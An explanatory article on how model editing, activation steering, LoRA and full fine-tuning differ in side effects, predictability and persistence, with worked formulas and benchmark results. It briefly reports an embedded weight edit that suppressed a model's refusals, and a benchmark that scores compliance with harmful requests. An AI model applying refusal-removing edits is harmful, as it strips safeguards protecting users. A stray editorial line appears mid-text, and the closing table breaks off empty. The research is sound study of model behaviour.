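# Side effects of model editing and activation steering compared with full fine-tuning: how predictable they are and how long they last

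## Three ways to change a trained model, and what counts as a side effect

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numbers set during training. Developers often want to change its behaviour afterwards, for example to make it refuse more requests, flatter less, or give shorter answers. They can train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, and in *full fine-tuning* this training may alter every number in the model. In *model editing*, they work out a change to a small set of those numbers and write it in directly. *Activation steering* changes the model's intermediate calculations while it runs, without changing the stored numbers.

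Many people who work on editing and steering hope that a small, targeted change will have fewer unexpected effects than retraining. Whether they are right depends on what else the change affects, how predictable those effects are, and how long the change lasts.

### Weights, activations and directions

Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that stay fixed while the model answers a prompt. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes anew for each prompt while producing an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing learned algorithms that transform the activations step by step into an output.

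Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. Each layer then has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write what happens at layer $l$ as

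$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{Attn}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

Both blocks take the running vector $x$, called the *residual stream*, as input and add their result to it. This view of the transformer goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because each block adds to the stream, an extra vector added at layer 20 reaches every later layer, mixed in with the model's own contributions.

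Steering also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept or behaviour can correspond to a direction in the space of activations. For example, the residual stream has a slightly different average on prompts that ask for brevity than on prompts that ask for detail, and moving it further in the brevity direction should make answers shorter. The hypothesis holds only approximately. Some models, for instance, represent the days of the week as a circle. Models also seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving them directions that are nearly but not exactly at right angles, which researchers call *superposition*. Pushing activations along one direction then also pushes them slightly along others.

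A *circuit* is a set of connected components, such as attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) and neurons, that together compute some behaviour. A direction computes nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, which are parts of the architecture, from the concepts that researchers assign to directions, which are hypotheses about what the model uses. Circuits form during training without anyone designing them, and they can be strange. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face) by using Fourier transforms. Researchers worked out how it did this only afterwards.

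### Making answers shorter

To make a model's answers shorter through full fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts and pairs each with a short answer. The training algorithm computes the probability the model gives to each next token of the short answer, calculates whether to increase or decrease each weight to raise that probability, changes all the weights slightly, and repeats. Nobody specifies which weights should make answers short or what rule the model should learn. The same examples are consistent with several rules: "stop early", "leave out the caveats", "skip the explanation", and "be brief when the prompt looks like these prompts".

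The process is expensive, because the computer has to hold extra bookkeeping for every weight. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is the cheaper variant. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, an addition of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers in place of nearly 17 million. In experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind once the data exceeded what the small matrices could hold. Equal scores don't imply equal insides, though. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure.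 A result about the side effects of LoRA therefore needn't carry over to full fine-tuning.

Steering starts from a direction, and the usual way to get one is to subtract averages. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built a brevity direction from two sets of prompts, one that elicits long answers and one that asks for a very brief summary without preamble. They ran both sets through the model, recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's turn, averaged within each set, and took the difference. In the notation of *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026),

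$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j} b_j - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i} a_i,$$

where the $b_j$ are the activations on the $n_B$ brief-answer prompts and the $a_i$ those on the $n_A$ long-answer prompts, all from the same layer. To steer, the developer replaces each activation $x$ at that layer with $x + \alpha v$. The number $\alpha$ is the *steering strength*, and a negative value pushes towards longer answers.

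The difference of means contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts, wanted or not, so the choice of prompts matters a lot. Suppose the residual stream holds just two numbers, which average (3, 1) on the brief prompts and (1, 2) on the others. The steering direction is then (2, −1), and a strength of 0.5 moves every activation by (1, −0.5). If the first number tracks brevity and the second tracks formality, steering towards brevity also makes answers less formal, because the brief prompts happened to be less formal.

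Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, used this construction on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. For school maths problems, they contrasted solutions with more than 1,000 tokens of working with those that had fewer than 100. Adding the resulting vector lengthened the working and subtracting it had the opposite effect, in models of 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In all three, accuracy fell when the working got shorter.

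The same paper also tests model editing. Sun and colleagues measured each attention head's average contribution along the short-reasoning direction and found that about 2% of heads stood out. They removed the component along that direction from those heads' output matrices, which changed 0.1% of the model's weights. They wanted to stop the model from thinking too briefly, the opposite of the developer's aim here, and accuracy across several maths benchmarks rose by 2.43%. An edit for shorter answers would instead strengthen that component.

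Glass and colleagues did something similar with their brevity direction, but across many more matrices. They amplified it in the matrices that write to the residual stream. This is *embedded steering*, a steering intervention written permanently into the weights. On prompts that already asked for a very brief summary, the average answer across five models fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. In early trials, amplifying by the same full amount in every layer had produced broken text, so they tuned a separate strength for each layer to balance shorter answers against disturbance to the model's other predictions.

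### What counts as a side effect

A *side effect* is any change in behaviour other than the one intended. To measure one, researchers compare the changed model with the original on the same prompts. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, do this for steering with tests of language quality, of abilities such as mathematics and following instructions, and of safety and reliability. They orient every score so that higher is better and compute

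$$\Delta M(\alpha) = M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{steered}}(\alpha),$$

so that a positive value means steering made the model worse on that test. Negative values are side effects too. If a brevity vector happened to make a model more truthful, that would be welcome, but nobody asked for it.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect of steering on the target behaviour a self-effect and the effect on any other behaviour a cross-effect. These terms are useful for all three methods, and the cross-effects are the side effects. A test can detect a cross-effect only if it gives the other behaviour a chance to occur, so a test on coding questions alone would miss a loss of warmth towards an upset customer.

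Some side effects come with the target behaviour, whatever the method. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prompted three chat models to be concise, without changing their weights or activations. A judge model compared the results with answers to a neutral prompt and picked the concise answer as the more expert one only 25.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Adding a steering vector to restore expertise in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model raised its expertise score from 28.1% to 66.0%, but lowered its conciseness score from 81.2% to 36.7%.

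Comparisons between methods have to account for how much each one changes the target behavior. If fine-tuning halves the length of answers and steering shortens them by a tenth, fine-tuning will probably show more side effects for that reason alone. A fair test compares side effects when the methods have an equal effect on the target, or measures them as each method's strength increases.

*Predictability* is how well someone can state the side effects before making the change. In a task designed by Ong and colleagues, a forecaster receives a steering direction, the model's weights and only text that the model produced without steering. The forecaster then has to say which other behaviours will change most and whether each will rise or fall. Predictability is separate from size. For some uses, twenty side effects that a developer can list in advance would be easier to live with than two that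 nobody foresaw.

### How long a change lasts

*Persistence* has three senses that are easy to confuse. While the intervention is on, the effect has to hold up through long answers and on unfamiliar prompts. Retrained or edited weights are always active. A steering vector acts only where the software running the model adds it; Ong and colleagues add theirs at every position in the prompt and answer.

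The methods also differ in what remains after someone removes the intervention. Steering leaves almost nothing, because once a developer switches off the vector, the next conversation runs on the original model. Text that the model wrote under steering still influences what follows if it stays in the conversation. A developer can detach a LoRA addition that is stored separately, and can undo an edit using a record of what it changed. The practical way to reverse full fine-tuning is to restore a saved copy of the old weights.

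The remaining sense concerns further training. Companies and users routinely fine-tune models that someone else has already adjusted, often for unrelated purposes. An edit can stay in the weights through this training while its effect on behaviour fades. Glass and colleagues also embedded an edit that suppressed refusals, and after ordinary fine-tuning much of the refusal behaviour returned, although the edit was still almost entirely intact. Checking that an edit is still in the weights is therefore no substitute for testing the model's behaviour. Training can't erase a run-time vector, which is stored outside the weights, but it can change the model the vector was made for.

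### The case for targeted methods

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), published at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, makes the fullest recent case that steering belongs beside fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting models. It compares the three on eight criteria, two of which bear on side effects: *specificity*, meaning a precise change with little spillover into unrelated behaviour, and *reversibility*, meaning the change can be undone without lasting effects. In its comparison, steering does well on both, while full fine-tuning is prone to forgetting and unintended drift. The paper recommends retraining for global, permanent changes and steering for local, conditional or temporary ones.

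Steering is reversible almost by construction, at least when the vector is added at run time. Its specificity has to be tested, and the evidence for it here is thinner. Ostermann and colleagues rated the methods from earlier publications without running a new comparison, and they call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive". They also list side effects from overlapping concepts among the open problems. Yang and colleagues have since found, on two small Gemma models, that no steering method beat a well-written prompt on the target without larger side effects overall. The contrast between landscape and trajectory is also less sharp than it sounds, because *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximate equivalence between changing weights and changing activations.

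Another argument for adjusting a trained network by hand is that the model has already learned many concepts from text, and some changes may be easier to express in those concepts than in a prompt or a set of examples. Training doesn't always produce what the trainer intended, as the many rules behind "short answers" suggest, so adjusting the network by hand isn't necessarily a step backwards from training it with better data or a better reward.

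(delete "I find...", a drafting slip.)

The argument applies less clearly to a difference of means, because the researcher's choice of prompts defines the concept in that case. A single vector may still pick up fewer accidental features of the examples than full fine-tuning does, because it has a few thousand adjustable numbers rather than billions.

The advocates make three main claims that experiments can test. Most of the controlled evidence on these claims comes from open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, but Thinking Machines notes that the leading models now have more than a trillion.

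**Targeted changes are more predictable than full fine-tuning.** To test this, researchers have to write down a forecast of each method's side effects, make the change, and compare the forecast with the result, keeping the effect on the target equal across methods. Small side effects from steering on a handful of benchmarks would not be enough evidence, since the benchmarks may miss the behaviours that changed.

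**Researchers can detect unintended circuits that training has created.** A model fine-tuned on short answers might have learned to drop safety warnings, and a test of answer length would not reveal it. In the cleanest experiments, researchers plant a known quirk in a model and check whether people who don't know about it can find it by comparing the model's internals before and after training. Success is easier to score with a planted quirk than with a natural one, because the researchers already know the right answer.

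Steering with a difference-of-means vector prevents such circuits from forming, because it leaves the weights unchanged. But the vector can still drive existing circuits with activations that were rare in training, and the resulting behaviour may be just as unwelcome. Methods also differ in how much training they avoid. Several of the steering methods that Yang and colleagues tested learn their vectors from examples by optimisation, and Glass and colleagues optimised the layer strengths of their brevity edit.

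## When a weight change and an activation change are the same thing

Adila and colleagues derived an approximate equivalence between changing weights and changing activations, which gives reason to doubt that steering has milder side effects than training. If the two kinds of change were exactly equivalent, they would have the same side effects. They are exactly equivalent in a few cases, but more often they match only while the change is small or only for some inputs, and their side effects differ where they don't match.

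### Changes that depend on the input

Nearly all of a transformer's weights are in matrices. A matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into $Wx + b$, where $b$ is the bias, a fixed vector that many current models leave out. Adding $\Delta W$ to the matrix changes the output by $\Delta W x$, so the size and direction of the change can vary with the input. A steering vector adds the same $\alpha v$ for every input.

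Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both into one formula:

$$y' = (W + \alpha\,\Delta W)\,x + (b + \alpha\,\Delta b).$$

Fine-tuning a layer can change both its weight matrix $W$ and its bias $b$, while LoRA in its usual form changes only $W$. Adding a steering vector $v$ to the layer's output is equivalent to changing only the bias, with $\Delta b = v$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, $v$ has 4,096 numbers, one-sixteenth as many as a rank-8 LoRA trains.

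When Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset can't be absorbed into the weights, they mean matrices without a bias. Any matrix turns an input of zero into an output of zero, so no choice of $\Delta W$ adds the same non-zero offset for every input. The developer needs a bias to hold the offset, and has to add one if the model has none.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), an early steering method, adds a constant vector $c$ to the outputs of selected attention heads to make answers more truthful. A matrix $Q$ then maps each head's output $a$ to the residual stream. Since $Q(a + c) = Qa + Qc$, the method adds the same vector $Qc$ to the stream at every token, and a bias of $Qc$ would have the same effect.

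Side effects depend heavily on whether a change varies with the input. For example, a LoRA addition might move activations towards brevity by 2 units on chat prompts and by 0 on requests for code. If half the prompts are chat and half are code, the constant vector with the same average effect would move both by 1. It would shorten chat answers half as much as the developer wanted, and it would also shorten code comments, which the developer didn't intend to change.

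Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn LoRA additions into steering vectors by this kind of averaging. They multiply the addition by a strength $\alpha$, work out how fast an activation $h$ changes as $\alpha$ rises from zero, and average that rate over $M$ sample inputs:

$$v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left.\frac{\partial h(x_m,\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\right|_{\alpha=0}.$$

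No other constant vector fits those rates with a smaller average squared error. The conversion is still inexact because individual inputs differ from the average, as in the chat and code example, and because the activation doesn't change in a straight line as the strength grows. Kunda and colleagues bound the error from curvature by a term proportional to $\alpha^2$, so doubling the strength quadruples the bound. They also show that keeping the second derivatives small limits both errors. Their vectors controlled behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods did, singly and in combination.

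A weight change can therefore be more selective than a constant vector, but this is an advantage only if the change takes effect on the right inputs. For example, a LoRA addition that shortens answers only when the prompt resembles its training prompts is too selective if the goal is shorter answers in general.

### Removing a direction exactly

Some activation changes do depend on the input and still fit into the weights without any loss. Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's formal tone, and has a steering direction $d$ of length 1 for formality. The dot product $d^\top h$ measures how much of $d$ the activation $h$ contains. To remove it while the model runs, the developer subtracts that much of $d$:

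$$h' = h - d\,(d^\top h).$$

Now take a matrix that writes to the residual stream, with input $x$ and contribution $h = Wx$. Substituting gives

$$h' = Wx - d\,d^\top W x = (W - d\,d^\top W)\,x.$$

The bracketed expression is itself a matrix, so the developer can compute it once, save it in place of $W$, and run the model as usual. Glass and colleagues make this replacement for every matrix that writes to the stream: the token embedding and the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks. The stream is the sum of these matrices' contributions, so if none of them has a component along $d$, the stream doesn't either.

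If the stream has two numbers and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, a contribution of (2, 1) contains 2 units of formality, and removing them leaves (0.8, −0.6). A contribution of (−4, 3) contains no formality, so it doesn't change. A constant offset can't do this because it would shift both contributions by the same amount.

The result is exact if nothing nonlinear sits between the matrix and the stream, and if the developer also removes $d$ from any biases. For partial removal, Glass and colleagues use $W - a\,d\,d^\top W$ with $a$ between 0 and 1, which scales each contribution once. Code that scales the whole running stream after every layer would instead shrink the early contributions repeatedly. At $a = 0.5$, three such steps would reduce the formality that the first layer wrote to an eighth of its original size. Full removal avoids this problem because removing something twice has the same effect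 as removing it once.

To strengthen a behaviour, the developer flips the sign and uses $W + a\,d\,d^\top W$. This multiplies the activation's existing component along $d$, so it can't produce a feature that is absent, as Glass and colleagues point out. The formula also implies that a component of −2 becomes −3 at $a = 0.5$, so an edit meant to make answers more formal could make some casual ones more casual. Adding a constant vector would push both formal and casual answers towards formality. Two developers could therefore start from the same direction, both say they had "steered towards formality", and get different side effects.

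### Matching fine-tuning while the change is small

Fine-tuning has no reason to produce a weight change of such a tidy form. To see what steering can copy of it, Adila and colleagues look inside the feed-forward block. In most current models it computes

$$\text{FFN}(h) = W_d\,m, \qquad m = \phi(a_g)\odot a_u, \qquad a_g = W_g h,\quad a_u = W_u h,$$

where $\phi$ is a smooth nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose a developer steers the input of this block by a small $\Delta h$. Ignoring squared and higher terms, the output changes by

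$$W_d\big[\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u\odot (W_g\,\Delta h) + \phi(a_g)\odot (W_u\,\Delta h)\big].$$

If the developer instead makes small changes to all three matrices, the output changes by

$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[\phi'(a_g)\odot a_u\odot (\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(a_g)\odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\big].$$

The brackets have the same form, but for them to be equal, one vector $\Delta h$ would have to satisfy both $W_g\,\Delta h = \Delta W_g\,h$ and $W_u\,\Delta h = \Delta W_u\,h$. That is hard to satisfy because the inner vectors of this block usually have several times as many entries as $\Delta h$. The term $(\Delta W_d)\,m$ has no counterpart in the steering formula. Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, a blog post on the same work, add that steering before the block can't reproduce any part of this term that lies outside the outputs $W_d$ can produce.

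Steering the block's output before the skip connection is added avoids the problem, because a sufficiently flexible change to the output can copy any change to the matrices that produced it. But it does not change the part of the stream that bypasses the block through the skip connection. In a small Llama 3.2 model, feed-forward outputs made up only 40–70% of the size of a layer's total output. Adila and colleagues therefore recommend steering the sum of the block's output and the skip connection, at what they call the post-block site.

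Steering at the post-block site also has a drawback, because it acts on a sum and may be unable to separate the parts. Adila and colleagues prove that when a linear post-block adjustment is used to copy a linear adjustment of the feed-forward output, the smallest possible relative error is a weighted average of $\sin^2\theta_i$, where the $\theta_i$ are angles between the patterns at the two sites across a set of inputs. If all the angles were 30 degrees, the post-block adjustment would miss at least a quarter of the squared change.

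They also give an example in which each method can make a change that the other can't. A layer turns a number $x$ into $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An input of 2 gives 4, and an input of −2 gives −2. A developer who wants to double the first output and leave the second alone can triple the weight on the ReLU term. Linear steering multiplies the whole sum, so doubling the first output has the side effect of turning −2 into −4. If the developer wants to double both outputs, steering works but reweighting the ReLU term doesn't, because that term is zero for negative inputs.

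"Steering" here covers more than a difference of means. Adila and colleagues train a small network at every layer, and its output depends on the activation it receives. In the version of their paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, they report accuracy within 0.4–1.5% of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. In an earlier version, a variant with one trained, constant vector per layer fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks, on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

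Equal accuracy also doesn't imply equal behaviour. In the blog post, Adila and Cooper take the exact difference between the fine-tuned and original activations at each layer and add it to the original model. This necessarily reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, including all its side effects. When they use the best linear approximation of the difference instead, the output probabilities move away from the fine-tuned model's, often further than those of an existing steering method. The paper states that its theory is local and first-order and may fail when changes are large.

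### Turning up the strength

Xu and colleagues study what happens outside that range. They separate two effects that a test of finished answers would mix up. *Preference* is the tendency towards the target concept. *Utility* is the ability to give a coherent answer that does the task, whichever way the concept goes. For a request to review a restaurant, they would compare a positive review with a matching negative one. If the model gives them probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, then

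$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}.$$

Suppose the original model gives the two reviews probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02. Preference is then 1.1 and utility −2.4. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference doubles to 2.2 while utility drops to −4.6. The positive review is now more likely relative to the other, but the model is much less likely to write either one.

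Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA additions and changes to a single feed-forward matrix in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. All three methods gave similar curves. As strength increased, preference rose almost linearly and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions.

Their explanation is that activations in ordinary use stay near a thin curved region, or *manifold*, and that later layers have only learned to handle activations near it. A small push along a straight line stays close to the region, and a large one leaves it. They describe the loss by a factor $D(\alpha)$ between 0 and 1 and fit

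$$\text{preference} = (g\alpha + p)\,D(\alpha) + c, \qquad \text{utility} = u\,D(\alpha) + c',$$

where $g$ measures how well the push lines up with the concept and $p$, $u$, $c$ and $c'$ are constants.

The fits are close, with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most settings (1 would be perfect). I think they describe the trade-off well but are weaker evidence for the manifold.

The preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters, which Xu and colleagues fitted to measurements from across the range of strengths, so a developer can't use it to predict where quality will start to fall without first running the steered model. The utility score also covers only the two reference answers, so it wouldn't reflect a change in a third behaviour, such as a loss of formality. Since the fine-tuning in this comparison changed only one matrix, the similar curves don't show that full fine-tuning behaves the same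 way.

### Writing a fact into a matrix

We can describe the side effects of model editing more precisely, at least inside one layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which treats the output matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block as a memory. When the model processes "Space Needle", the matrix receives an input vector, the *key* $k$, and returns an output vector, the *value* $v = Wk$, which helps later layers produce "Seattle".

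To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME uses a key $k^*$ and a new value $v^*$. The key is the matrix's input at the last token of the name, averaged over texts with different random openings. The value is an activation that an optimiser finds without changing the weights. The optimiser searches for a value that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". ROME then calculates the weight change algebraically.

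Let the columns of $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values already in the memory. ROME looks for the new matrix $\hat W$ that disturbs them least while storing the new fact exactly:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k^* = v^*.$$

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made $W$ the best fit to the old pairs, which means $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. With the constraint, the best fit satisfies $\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^{*\top}$ for some vector $\Lambda$. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k^{*\top}$, so

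$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia text. The change has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of the vector $\Lambda$.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, work out what this does to every other fact. A fact with key $k$ has its value shifted by the intended change, $v^* - Wk^*$, times

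$$p = \frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

If keys have two numbers, with $C = \text{diag}(4, 1)$ and $k^* = (1, 1)$, then $C^{-1}k^* = (0.25, 1)$ and the denominator is 1.25. A fact with key (1, 0) gets 0.25/1.25, or 20% of the change, and a fact with key (0, 1) gets 80%. Both keys are at the same angle to $k^*$, but the first number tends to be larger in magnitude in existing keys, so the minimisation puts most of the change on the second. The fraction can also be negative. A fact with key (1, −1) moves by 60% in the opposite direction.

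The fraction is zero only if the two keys are at right angles after a rescaling that evens out the covariance. Hu and colleagues computed it for many pairs of facts in the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, and found non-zero values in every layer they examined. Most were close to zero, but a minority were much larger. The keys were closer to right angles in larger models. With repeated edits, the shifts add up and eventually make the model's answers worse.

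A developer can compute $p$ for any fact on a list before making the edit. Full fine-tuning offers nothing comparable, because the weight change doesn't exist until training has finished.

### Spreading edits out and keeping them apart

ROME stores one fact at a time in one layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. It drops the demand that each new fact be exact, and balances the errors on old and new facts. If $K_1$ holds the new keys and $R$ the changes that their values still need, the update is

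$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ is the covariance of the old keys times a weight that sets how strongly to protect them.

In the two-number example, with $C_0 = \text{diag}(4, 1)$, the edited key now gets 56% of the intended change, key (1, 0) gets 11%, and key (0, 1) gets 44%. The edit and the spillover are both smaller, but the other two keys still change by 20% and 80% as much as the edited key.

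MEMIT makes up the shortfall by editing several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the activation that layer 8 should have for each new fact. The edit to layer 3 is meant to cover a sixth of the gap between the current activation and this target, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8 is meant to cover the rest. MEMIT reruns the model after each edit to get fresh keys, because changing layer 3 changes the inputs of layers 4 to 8. Using several layers keeps each matrix change small, but it doesn't remove spillover, since a fact whose key resembles the edited one in all six layers still receives much of the change.

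Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to stop the spillover altogether. They collect keys $K_0$ for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and look for directions that none of those keys use, which together form the *null space*. A projection matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector in those directions and deletes the rest, so $PK_0 = 0$. AlphaEdit then permits only weight changes of the form $\Delta P$:

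$$(W + \Delta P)\,K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta P K_0 = WK_0.$$

The protected keys return the same values as before, however large the edit.

The two-number example has no unused direction, so AlphaEdit couldn't write anything there. If we add a third number that existing keys barely use, so that $C = \text{diag}(4, 1, 0.005)$, and edit the key (1, 1, 1), ROME would send about 0.1% of the change to key (1, 0, 0) and 0.5% to key (0, 1, 0), because its formula puts most of the change in directions that existing keys barely use. AlphaEdit would send them nothing. But a fact outside the Wikipedia sample with key (0, 0, 1) would get as much of the change as the edited fact.

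In real models the covariance rarely has eigenvalues of exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero. This makes the protection very good but not perfect. Earlier edits are less protected than the Wikipedia facts because the method penalises disturbing them but doesn't rule it out.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) point to further conditions in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. The method has to find the right key, and it computes the null space only once, from a fixed sample, while successive edits use up the available space. In their tests, performance held through about 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Later training can also cause difficulty by changing the keys.

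### From an exact change to an unknown answer

All these formulas apply only to the output of the layer the developer changed. The model's answer also depends on all the later layers, which are nonlinear.

The same change can affect one prompt and not another. Suppose a later neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds zero, and an edit raises that input by 0.5. If the input was −1 on a prompt, the output stays at zero. If it was −0.2, the output rises to 0.3, and whatever the neuron contributes to now appears on that prompt.

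The rescaling steps between layers cause a less obvious kind of spillover. Before a block reads the residual stream, most models divide the vector by a measure of its length. Suppose the stream is (5, 12), with length 13, and the second number tracks formality. The next block reads formality as 12/13, or 0.92. A steering vector that adds 11 to only the first number gives (16, 12), with length 20, so formality falls to 12/20, or 0.60. The steering vector reduced the formality reading by about a third even though it was at a right angle to the formality direction.

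An edit is certain to have no effect on later layers only if the edited layer's output stays exactly the same. With AlphaEdit, this happens when every key in a prompt lies in the protected set and the null space is exact. For any other prompt, predicting the effects requires running the model or approximating the later layers, as in attempts to forecast the effects of a steering vector.

A developer can also find the exact change after full fine-tuning, by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. A steering vector or a rank-one edit has the practical advantage of being available before anyone runs the altered model and of entering at one place. A forecaster can follow that single known change through the later layers, whereas full fine-tuning changes every matrix differently.

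## Side-by-side tests of steering, LoRA and full fine-tuning

The effects of a steering vector may be easier to trace through a model than those of full fine-tuning, but its side effects may still be larger. Researchers compare methods by using each one to move the same model towards the same target, then measuring what else changes. The results for full fine-tuning are the least settled because few experiments have both given it the same targets as steering and made its strength adjustable.

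### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a benchmark that compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering directly. Each target is a concept, and the model has to bring it into answers to unrelated instructions. If the concept were baking, a good answer to a question about tax returns would mention baking and still explain tax returns. A judge model gives every answer a score from 0 to 2 for concept expression ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

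$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. An answer full of baking that ignores the tax question gets nothing.

Prompting came first and fine-tuning second. Sparse autoencoders did badly. These networks break activations down into a large set of features, each with a direction that a developer can steer along. The low score was partly due to how Wu and colleagues chose the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. A method's low rank in such a comparison can therefore be due more to how researchers set it up than to what it can do.

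AxBench is a narrow test of side effects because it measures only relevance and fluency. It ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, and only on the smaller of its two models.

### Eleven side effects in one score

Yang and colleagues used the same task but looked for many more side effects. Their test suite, SteerScope (October 2026), covers 23 methods: 19 ways of steering, two ways of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. They ran the methods on Gemma 2 chat models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For training data, another model wrote 72 pairs of answers for each of 500 concepts, with one answer in each pair containing the concept and the other not.

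Eleven measures track side effects. The judge's scores for relevance and fluency are two of them. Four cover ability: language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and the following of precise instructions. Two count how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Another two measure social bias, in questions that have a clear answer and in questions that don't, and the last measures truthfulness. Yang and colleagues divide each loss $\Delta M_j$ by the range $s_j$ of its scale and average the results:

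$$\text{composite} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\Delta M_j}{s_j}.$$

A composite of 0.10 means the measures got worse by an average of a tenth of their range. Improvements count as negative losses, so they can hide side effects. If steering made a model 20 points worse at mathematics and 20 points less likely to comply with harmful requests, the two changes would cancel out.

No steering method, at any strength, produced a stronger effect than prompting on either model while keeping its composite side-effect score at or below the prompt's. A-PSR, which adds a learned direction at every layer and sets the strength separately for each token, came closest. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite scores of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods that learned their intervention by optimisation generally did better than those that computed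 it from averages.

The result doesn't depend much on the equal weighting. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures and checked each time whether any other method had both a stronger effect and fewer side effects than the prompt. When all weightings were equally likely, no method did in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger. When the draws put most of the weight on a few measures, the figures were 89% and 92%. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt.

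Steering still has a role where the prompt is too weak. A-PSR had a stronger effect than the prompt, though with worse side effects, and a developer who needs that effect can't get it by strengthening the prompt. The targets also suit prompting unusually well, because a chat model can already mention a topic on request. Prompting may work less well against habits that are harder to change by instruction. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for eight kinds of social bias, and these reduced bias more than prompting did in every comparison. The average improvement was 12.8% on the dataset used to tune the vectors, but only 1% on another, StereoSet.

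### Concept gain against lost relevance

Yang and colleagues ran a separate test of other languages, for which they published every method's raw scores at a single strength. The table below uses their English results. Both columns show the change from the unchanged model, in points on the judge's scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B |
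|---|---|---|---|---|
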